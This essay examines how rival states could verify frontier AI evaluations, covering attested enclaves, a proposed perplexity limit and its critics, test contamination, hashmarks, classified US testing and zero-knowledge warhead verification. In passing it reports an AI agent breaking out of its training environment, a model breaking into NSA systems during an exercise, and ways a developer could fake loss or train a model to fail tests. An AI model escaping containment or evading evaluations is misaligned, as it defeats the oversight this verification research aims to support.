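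*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes an enclave that would let evaluators study a model's internal activity without seeing its weights. A standard interface would expose selected signals, and a controlled exit would limit how much could leave the enclave. According to the proposal, the enclave technology is ready for production, but engineers still have to build and test the interface. The think tank Pour Demain has proposed a similar system. Tinfoil (2026) describes it as offering limited access to activations and gradients, along with ways to alter the model's internal activity.

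The design suits a company and an outside evaluator better than it suits A and B. A would want the enclave to release as little as possible, but B's testers would want many internal signals, each of which reveals a little more about the model. The two states would also have to agree on where to put the machine. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI (2025) warns that enclaves are not secure enough against targeted, active attacks by a hostile administrator. The administrator would work for whichever state hosts the machine, and might tamper with the test for A or steal the model for B.

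A and B could get part of the benefit by automating the fine-tuning. The approved code could fine-tune a copy of the model inside the enclave, run the test again, release only the higher score and delete the copy. B would then know how the model performs after fine-tuning without having the fine-tuned model. But B's testers couldn't investigate a strange result immediately, because any new code would need both states' approval. Approval was slow even in the pilot that Trask and colleagues describe.

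## Perplexity as a proposed limit on AI capability

Most of the tests described so far are hard to attest because skilled people have to draw out the model's abilities, approve new code or handle hazardous tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes limiting AI by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Measuring perplexity seems to require none of this work. He asks AI companies to adopt it as a common measure of progress that could inform shared safety standards. He proposes promises among companies rather than a treaty, but states like A and B could use the same measure. It is a good test case because B could easily check the arithmetic, while experts disagree about what the number means.

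### What perplexity measures

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Perplexity describes only the base model, the model that pretraining produces.

To calculate it, a tester feeds the base model a text it has never seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If the text has N tokens, with probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

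- cross-entropy loss: L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N
- perplexity = e^L

Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is (0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079) / 3 = 1.386, and the perplexity is 4. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

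Pachocki chose this measure because predicting data well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well. He thinks most other AI methods use the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor, so progress in compression is key to understanding progress in AI.

### OpenAI's figures and its proposed limits

Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured all 13 losses on the same hidden sample of its own code. Public benchmark questions often appear in models' training data, which is why OpenAI prefers private text, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

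GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's newest models are below 0.8. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability a model gives to the right token rises from 37% to 47%.

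Loss has also started falling faster. Cotra and Denain estimate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. At the newer rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months.

Pachocki matched losses to capabilities after the capabilities had appeared. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A and B therefore can't tell from a forecast for 0.70 whether to expect better theorems or better advice about viruses.

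Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Companies would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models' behaviour and had better tools for monitoring it. They would also agree on common ways to test models and to check one another's safety claims. Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be.

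Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how capable AI may become relative to people and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. In September, OpenAI temporarily halted work on its own strongest models when an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment. Constantin notes that the essay does not specify a first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty for breaking the rules.

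### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he says he is eager to collaborate on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

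One is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, which set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

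A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

The index covers general ability and does not specifically measure weapons-related ability. Still, o3 did better than most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test while its loss was almost the same as GPT-4o's, which is a serious failure of validity for a trigger about biology.

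OpenAI's losses show a sharp break in trend in 2026, but two broad capability indices don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to game, because a company could change how it trains a model so that the loss gets worse but the model doesn't, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). A state trying to stay under a limit wants a bad loss, which is easier to fake than a good loss on unseen text. For example, A could take 14% off the probability of every ordinary token and spread it over thousands of tokens that never occur in normal text. A loss of 0.76 would then be measured as 0.91, which is about the same as GPT-4's. The ordinary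 tokens would keep their ranking, so the model would be just as useful. The approved code could catch this by ignoring the junk tokens and rescaling the rest, but A could try other tricks. Extra training on similar text before the measurement might undo some of them, but A and B would then be arguing about elicitation again.

His third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. "That may be a more dangerous path," he writes, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Reinforcement learning can reward behaviour that nobody intended. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for it and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The worry is plausible, but nobody has tried such a limit, so the size of the effect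 is unknown.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* roughly estimates how much progress a perplexity limit would leave untouched, using 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress (with a plausible range of 35% to 75%) didn't depend on better perplexity. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and doubts whether the result carries over to the leading companies' models. If it does, A and B would have to tighten the limit every year just to hold capability steady, whereas Altman and Brockman expect limits to loosen.

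### What a common hidden text would solve

Kaplan points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two curves can therefore be compared. A loss of 0.80 at one company may reflect a better model than a loss of 0.75 at the other.

A and B could fix this with a shared hidden text. Each state would supply a newly written half on harmless subjects and encrypt it for an enclave. The enclave would run A's base model on the whole text once and sign the loss.

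A perplexity test would be one of the easiest tests to attest. The program is short, and it needs no answer key, grading model, tools or repeated attempts. The calculation is fixed, which suits zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation. If the text leaked, A and B would have to replace it, but the leak would not help anyone make a weapon. The text can be millions of tokens long, so chance would affect the average far less than it affects a score on 100 tasks. OpenAI's own sample is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of its curve is an artefact of the measurement.

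The two states would also have to agree on units, because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives 0.2 for both. Ivanov made this kind of correction.

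The choice of text may matter less than expected. Some critics worry that OpenAI's measure favours recent models because their training focuses on code. Ivanov measured perplexity on mixtures of web pages, code and other material. The results correlated strongly, though those for individual datasets did so less consistently.

Using a common text would not solve the harder problems. A could still deliberately worsen its model's loss, or improve the model with reinforcement learning after the test. It could also submit a weaker base model than the one it built on, unless B can trace the finished model back through training. The loss would also be a poor measure of how dangerous the model is in biology. A might remove virology from the training data of an excellent general model, which would then have a low loss but give a novice little help. Or it might train a small model mostly on biology,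 which would predict ordinary text badly but be more dangerous. Measuring loss on virology papers would be more relevant to the threat, but predicting a paper is still very different from guiding a novice through an experiment.

### The case for a crude measure

Even so, there is a good case for using perplexity. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, calls it a natural metric for limits in many schemes for slowing AI. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity takes account of better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, has said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train. A compute cap at that level would have allowed all of those models.

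Pretraining loss, which determines perplexity, has also held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Developers can measure this loss throughout pretraining, so B could learn that A's model was approaching a limit before A had finished training it.

The strength of this case depends on the danger. For biological weapons, A and B can write tasks and compare the results with laboratory trials, so they would be foolish to rely on perplexity alone. Pachocki, Altman and Brockman are mainly worried about people losing control of AI, and nobody has a validated test for that. Drivers with the same blood alcohol level differ in how badly they drive, but many countries still limit it because police can measure it quickly and everyone knows the limit in advance. A perplexity limit that only halved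 the speed of progress might similarly be worth having, and Ivanov allows that half might even be the right amount. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because drivers can't easily change the reading without drinking less.

### Ease of attestation and relevance

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are more directly related to the danger than perplexity is, but they would be harder for B to verify.

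The speed of AI research is the hardest to measure in an enclave. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. An enclave cannot calculate these from a model's weights. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

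METR's recent work at Anthropic shows that such access can be difficult even for a non-profit the company invited in, and B's inspectors could expect less access than METR had. METR estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, but the true figure could be anywhere from a 30% increase to a tripling. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Anthropic didn't let METR compare the computing power it spent on capabilities with what it spent on safety. Anthropic also barred METR from publishing the company's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms.

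A novice with a dangerous model would ask follow-up questions, use tools and work for weeks. A perplexity test includes none of this, which makes it easy to attest but less relevant. A test that did include it would require A and B to agree on many more choices and B to trust many more people.

A and B could use perplexity, instead of a compute cap, to decide which models need the fuller tests, and use the results of those tests to decide whether to halt training. After a false alarm, A would then have to run an extra test instead of halting a training run. They would have to set the threshold cautiously and apply it to every model built on the same base, with a new test after each major round of reinforcement learning. A threshold of 0.89 would have selected GPT-4.5 for testing but missed o3. At 0.91, all four models in Kaplan's comparison would have been tested.

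## What makes a test specification hazardous to share

A perplexity test can use harmless text, but the tasks in a test about biological weapons must resemble the dangerous work closely enough to predict how well a model would do it. The more closely they resemble it, the more a reader could learn from them. The rest of the specification also contains sensitive information, though it would be useful to different people.

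| Part of the specification | What a reader would learn | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which attackers and methods the state fears, and which it has overlooked | A hostile state, or a group looking for ideas |
| Tasks | Which steps are difficult and important | Weapon-makers, and the developer of the tested model |
| Answer key | How to get past the difficult steps | Weapon-makers |
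| Grading rule | Which mistakes are fatal and which don't matter | Weapon-makers, and the developer of the tested model |
| Elicitation budget | Which prompts, tools and amounts of computing draw out the most ability | Rival developers, and people who misuse models |
| Threshold | How much help the state will tolerate | The developer of the tested model, who can aim just below it |

A weapon-maker could learn more from the answer key than from any other part of the specification, but how much depends on what they already know. A's government scientists may already know nearly everything in B's key, so the main danger in showing it to them is that copies could reach other people. A group without experts would learn far more from a hundred checked answers. Such a group would learn what to look for even from the tasks alone.

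The answer key also reveals what B knows. If an answer is more precise than anything in the published literature, A learns that B's scientists have worked it out, and may wonder why they tried. Gaps in the test are informative too, because B may not be watching for a method that no task covers. Cyber tests have a similar problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that estimating AI's threat to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A realistic test could therefore give A a list of weak points.

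Sharing the elicitation method can help a rival build better models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved performance on many tasks, and developers later built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. If B's testers found an equally good trick and wrote it into the specification, A could use it everywhere. A numerical test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build a model with that ability measure their progress.

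For these reasons among others, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues judge evaluations to be harder for rivals to cooperate on than verification methods or shared protocols. They warn that tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons could leak national-security information to the other side, and that joint testing may give a partner privileged access to systems it could sabotage. They don't rule out such work, but suggest that rivals could avoid the problem by working on less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. That would be good practice for A and B, though it wouldn't tell them whether a model can help a novice make a weapon.

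Rivals have sometimes shared the safe part of a dangerous subject. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Parts of a test specification may also be safe to share. A and B both have to know the threshold, and knowing that it is 60 doesn't help anyone build a weapon. They could probably also share an outline of the threat model and the rules for handling uncertainty. The tasks, the answer key and the detailed grading rules are much harder to share safely.

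### How leaked tasks distort a score

If a model has seen a test's tasks in training, its score may reflect memory instead of skill. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train on large portions of the internet. In *Position*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) write that contamination drastically reduces a test's usefulness for measuring how well a model handles new problems. Neither they nor Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues quantify how much it inflates scores. A company that runs a model on its own servers can record every prompt, including the test's tasks. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of tasks and withheld their fully private set.

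Even a little exposure may affect scores. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, a single correct example raised the scores of even some honest models. A larger leak could decide the result by itself. Suppose A's model can do 41% of tasks like these but has memorised the answers to 33 of the 100. It would get those 33 right and about 27 of the other 67, for a score of about 60, and A would have to halt.

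An accidental leak would therefore tend to hurt A, which wants a low score. If A obtained the tasks on purpose, it would train its model to fail them.

Volkswagen's emissions scandal shows how a tested party can use detailed knowledge of a test to cheat. Software in some of its cars recognised the official test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. Outside the test, it made the emission controls underperform. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne think it reasonable to suppose that Volkswagen couldn't have done this without knowing the test conditions so precisely. They add that an AI developer might not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout. So keeping the tasks secret would protect B only if B could also check that A hadn't swapped the model for the test.

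### Secrets on both sides

A has secrets too, and Bucknall, Trager and Osborne describe the combination as a mutual privacy problem. Let P<sub>M</sub> be the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P<sub>E</sub> and R<sub>M</sub> are the same things with the roles reversed. The problem is mutual when each side needs something that the other wants to hide:

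- P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅
- P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

A thorough evaluator would want access to most of what the model's owner keeps secret, including the training data and any version without safeguards. The evaluator, in turn, keeps its tasks, methods and metrics secret. The owner may not need to see the tasks themselves, but it wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and keeping its own systems secure. The owner could check this by watching the evaluator work, but that would expose the tasks. The conflict is worse in a treaty, because the state whose model is being tested would also want to check for itself that the tasks are fair.

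Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued in March 2025 that existing methods protected owners far better than evaluators. Several proposals assumed that the owner would see the whole audit. Evaluators also had little bargaining power, because testing was voluntary and a company could refuse it if it disliked their terms. Google's double-blind pilot has since shown that an evaluator can hide its prompts from a model's owner. But the owner's risks still get most of the attention. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, sorts the security risks of outside testing into seven categories. These include model theft, model manipulation and the bypassing of safeguards, and they mostly concern harm to the developer's model.

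A reasonable argument against hiding a test from the model's owner is that owners know their models best. After the testing organisation ARC (now METR) audited one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne reply that giving evaluators deeper access and more information would provide much of the same benefit while keeping them independent. B would have a further reason to decline A's help, because A wants the test to find nothing.

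### Why secrecy makes validity harder to judge

Experts have to read a test to decide whether it is valid. They need to check whether the tasks represent the real work and whether the answer key is right. A description such as "100 tasks on laboratory troubleshooting" is not enough, because the experts would want to check whether it is accurate.

Mistakes in a sealed key could easily change a verdict. Suppose A's model would answer 65 of the 100 tasks correctly, but a tenth of the answers in B's key are wrong. The grading program would reject six or seven of the model's correct answers, giving it a score of 58 or 59, and A would continue training. Having more experts read the key makes such errors less likely to remain, but also makes a leak more likely.

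Bricman's "hashmarks", a 2023 proposal that Bucknall, Trager and Osborne cite, would let people use an answer key without being able to read it. The idea comes from the way websites handle passwords. A well-run site stores only a hash of each password, and at each login it hashes what the user typed and compares the two. A hashmark treats the correct answer like a password:

1. Several experts each write questions with short answers. They hash each answer together with its question, and send an auditor the questions and the hashes.
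2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they are confident about, leave the rest blank, and return hashes of their answers.
3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree. This filters out many bad questions without the auditor ever seeing an answer.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text, with the hashed answers. A developer puts the questions to a model, hashes its answers in the same way and counts the matches.

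The hash function is deliberately slow, which makes guessing slow too. With the suggested settings, one hash takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Hashing each answer with its question prevents an attacker from preparing one table of hashes and using it against every question.

The scheme is attractive for A and B because A's scientists could read every question and judge its relevance. They could also hash their own answers and check them against B's key, which would confirm the answers they already knew without revealing the rest. B wouldn't learn which answers A's scientists knew.

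However, the protection is weak when the answer is guessable. As a harmless example, suppose the question is which chemical element has atomic number 74. One processor core could try all 118 known elements in about two hours. A multiple-choice question with four options would take four minutes. A state with 1,000 cores could try 10,000 plausible answers in about ten minutes. A language model can shorten the search by ranking the most likely answers first, so a hashmark that is secure when the auditor publishes it may become insecure as public models improve.

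Each answer must also have exactly one acceptable form. "Tungsten" and "wolfram" name the same element but have completely different hashes, so a model that gave the name not used in the answer key would get no credit. Good advice about a failed experiment can take many forms, so a hashmark can't grade it. The test is therefore limited to short factual questions, and the filter for agreement may narrow it further by removing questions on which experts differ, including some of the judgement calls novices most need help with.

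The published questions can themselves be hazardous because they show what experts consider important. The proposal acknowledges this danger, citing some violent groups that took up biological weapons only after their enemies had repeatedly expressed concern about how easy these weapons were to make. It suggests adding less sensitive questions as decoys, but these dilute the test. If only 10% of the questions are high-stakes, a model could score 90% while missing all of them.

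Hashmarks also don't stop A from training its model to fail the published questions or from misreporting the score. An attested run would deal with the misreporting. The scheme works best for an honest developer that wants to test its own model without holding a hazardous answer key.

### Classified testing in the United States

The United States has been developing its own secret capability test for domestic use. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), dated 2 June 2026, told agencies to create a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release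 the model to other trusted partners.

The order classifies the benchmarking process but has no provision for keeping the voluntary framework secret. The White House still decided not to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed it at a Washington meeting on 4 August, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

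The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government handed over 132 pages that month, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request, including the seven-page framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the stated grounds, which include national security, confidential business information and legal privilege.

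In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, argues that outsiders can't check the evaluators' competence, assumptions or results and must take the government's and the companies' word for them. This is largely right, although the order does name the deciding official and the kind of ability tested. Tested companies may not be much better off. The order promises to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", which the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor says leaves them little ability to challenge a decision.

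Events in June, before the framework existed, showed how hard it is to judge a verdict based on secret evidence. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, after the government had tested the model and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited by teiss. Three days later, the government issued an export-control directive covering access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by anyone who wasn't a US national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the directive. Ma (2026) reports that a cybersecurity executive who saw the research behind the directive said the work wasn't geared towards offensive purposes.

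The government's tests may have missed something, or officials may have misread the later research. Officials may also have been worried about something other than the model's capability. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what the testers tried, what they found and how much danger the government would accept.

One classified result reached the public at third hand. TechSpot, relaying *The Economist*, reports that Senator Mark Warner quoted the head of the NSA as saying that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, during an authorised exercise. It is not known whether this led to the order. The quotation leaves out what access the model had at the start and how much help it received, so readers can't work out what an outside attacker could do with the model. But foreign intelligence services may well have learned something useful about the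 NSA's defences from it.

Some critics of the framework accept that parts of a test should stay secret. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who says there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. Londoño wants the government to publish its definitions and criteria while withholding details that could help an attacker. Publishing the criteria would make favouritism easier to spot and give developers firmer grounds for an appeal, but it wouldn't show whether the classified tasks are a good measure of a model's ability to attack a network. B would have the same difficulty judging a sealed test written by A, and B couldn't sue for the documents.

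## How arms control has measured secret weapons

B would have to rely on a sealed test without seeing its contents. Nuclear-armed states have long had a similar problem with warheads, which they would like to check without revealing how to build one. They have also argued for years about how to interpret sound readings from good instruments. Work on warhead verification is mostly relevant to whether B can trust a hidden measurement, while the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground nuclear explosions, is mostly relevant to interpreting the result.

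### Attribute checks, template checks and information barriers

Past treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors could check by counting missile silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty on warheads in storage would be harder to verify. The state that owns the warheads, known as the host, might hand over a convincing fake for dismantlement and keep the real one, and the other side's inspector can't open the container.

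In an attribute check, the host and the inspector agree on a few unclassified properties of a warhead, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium, and an instrument gives a yes or no for each. In a template check, an instrument compares the object's radiation fingerprint with that of a reference warhead. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, note that one American system uses a fingerprint of only 16 numbers.

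Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that attribute checks are easier to cheat than template checks. Once the two sides have fixed the thresholds, the host knows which substitutions will pass. For example, if a warhead contains twice the agreed minimum of plutonium, the host could remove almost half and still pass. A template check would reveal the missing plutonium and could distinguish between types of warhead, but it needs a genuine warhead for comparison.

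The raw readings are highly classified in either case, so engineers have designed information barriers. These automated systems take the readings, compare them with the agreed values and show the inspector only a green or red light. The enclave in A and B's test is an information barrier for software, since it takes in the weights and tasks and releases only a score.

The capability trigger works like an attribute check and has the same weakness. If A knows the whole test specification, it also knows which dangerous models would score below 60. Comparing the hashes of two models is closer to a template check, but it is much stricter because even trivial fine-tuning changes a model's hash, while a warhead comparison can allow for small manufacturing differences.

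### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

An information barrier still collects the secret, so the host has to worry about leaks and the inspector about tampering. In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston published a zero-knowledge protocol for warheads in *Nature*, designed to avoid collecting the secret at all.

They had earlier explained the principle with marbles. Alice wants to prove that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out that number because he never learned how many marbles were already in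 the buckets.

In the warhead test, neutrons take the place of the marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors behind it record how many get through at each position. This would normally produce a picture of the warhead's insides. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, and a neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so the host can put some there before the test. The detectors contain no electronics that either side could rig.

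Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure in nine steps, which come down to these:

1. The two sides take a reference warhead, chosen at random, from a site where the host has deployed its weapons. They seal it and the item for inspection in containers and bring both to a dismantlement facility under guard.
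2. They agree on N<sub>max</sub>, the number of bubbles a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspector announces how to turn the containers and where to put the detectors.
4. The host works out N<sub>exp</sub>, the number of bubbles that a genuine warhead would produce at each position. In private, it preloads a pair of detectors for each position with N<sub>pre</sub> bubbles, so that N<sub>pre</sub> + N<sub>exp</sub> = N<sub>max</sub>.
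5. The inspector decides which detector of each pair goes behind the reference and which goes behind the other item.
6. The host exposes both items to the beam, and the two sides count the bubbles. If the items are identical, every detector shows about N<sub>max</sub>.

Suppose N<sub>max</sub> is 1,000 and a genuine warhead adds 300 bubbles at some position. The host preloads 700, so the total should come to 1,000, give or take about 32 (the square root of 1,000) by chance. The inspector learns nothing from the total, because it has been known since step 2. The inspector learns nothing from the random variation either, because the preload varies in the same way as the measurement.

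Suppose the host presents a fake that adds 420 bubbles at that position. With an honest preload, the total is 1,120, which exceeds 1,000 by nearly four times the usual variation. The host could bring the total back to 1,000 by preloading one detector with only 580, but that works only if the inspector happens to put that detector behind the fake. If the inspector puts it behind the reference, the reference comes out at 880 and the fake at 1,120. The host has a 50% chance of getting away with it once, and about a 3% chance of doing so five times in a row.

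Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tried this in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), using patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads, seven detectors and an N<sub>max</sub> of about 1,200. An identical pattern gave counts consistent with chance variation. Reversing the pattern, or adding or removing a steel cube, produced differences far too large to be chance. Replacing one steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect, because a genuine item would give a result at least that unusual about 1.3% of the time. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for such cases.

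They also calculated the odds for a host that presents many fakes at once. If there are n items including the reference, and β is the chance that a mismatched item and detector still pass, the host escapes with a probability of at most:

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten items and β = 0.1, this is 19%, and repeating the test lowers it further. The experiment used no nuclear material and tested only one orientation and one neutron energy, so it is stronger evidence for the principle than for a working inspection system.

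The host's secrets are safe only if the host is honest and careful. If it presents a fake, the inspector sees where the fake differs from the reference, which gives the host another reason not to cheat. Honest mistakes can also leak information. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at the US weapons laboratory Sandia point out that a slightly misplaced container would show up as edges in the picture. If the beam failed to switch on, the inspector would see the whole preload, which is a negative image of the warhead.

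The Sandia researchers were more impressed by the inspector's last-minute choice, which would work with other instruments too. B could choose computers the same way. If A offered twenty supposedly identical servers, B could pick one for the test at the last moment and take a few others home to dismantle. If A had rigged a large share of them, it would run a serious risk of being caught.

### The problem of the first genuine warhead

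Even a perfect match shows only that an item is the same as the reference. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, observe that items that all match one another could all be empty containers. They saw no way to avoid needing a reference that the inspector has independent grounds to believe is genuine. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) also treats such a reference as necessary for any template method, and describes its own physical "hash" of a warhead as useless without the hash of a genuine warhead to compare it with.

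Glaser and colleagues propose taking the reference warhead from a deployed weapon. A state that put fakes on its missiles would weaken its own deterrent, so a warhead from a randomly chosen missile is probably real. This is a good argument, but it rests on the host's incentives, not on the neutron measurement. Because nobody ever records the reference warhead's fingerprint, the warhead itself has to be present at each inspection, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has replaced it between inspections. An encrypted declaration submitted in advance could stop the host from changing its inventory later, but it wouldn't show that the reference warhead was genuine.

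A and B have the same problem with their test. A matching hash shows that the test in the enclave is the one they approved, but they need other evidence that the approved test measures the danger.

Picking at random from the copies that A's companies or army use every day could help B confirm the model's identity, because A would have little reason to run a weak model on those machines. But these users may never need virology. A model trained to fail at it could still be excellent at everything they want, so B could infer little about the model's skill in biology from A's reliance on it.

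The two parties also want to prove opposite things. A host wants to prove that an object is a weapon, and can use one genuine weapon as the standard. A wants to prove that its model is not dangerous, but no single harmless model can serve as the standard for that, because models can be dangerous in different ways.

### Equipment that the host and the inspector can both accept

Arms-control specialists distinguish two kinds of confidence in an instrument. *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau 2015) defines certification as the process by which the host becomes confident that sensitive information will stay secure, and authentication as the process by which the inspector becomes confident that the reported result reflects the true state of the object. An AI attestation supplies part of the evidence for authentication. The two goals conflict in practice because each side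 wants to keep the instrument after checking it. The host is concerned that the inspector might add a way to spy, and the inspector is concerned that the host might add a way to cheat.

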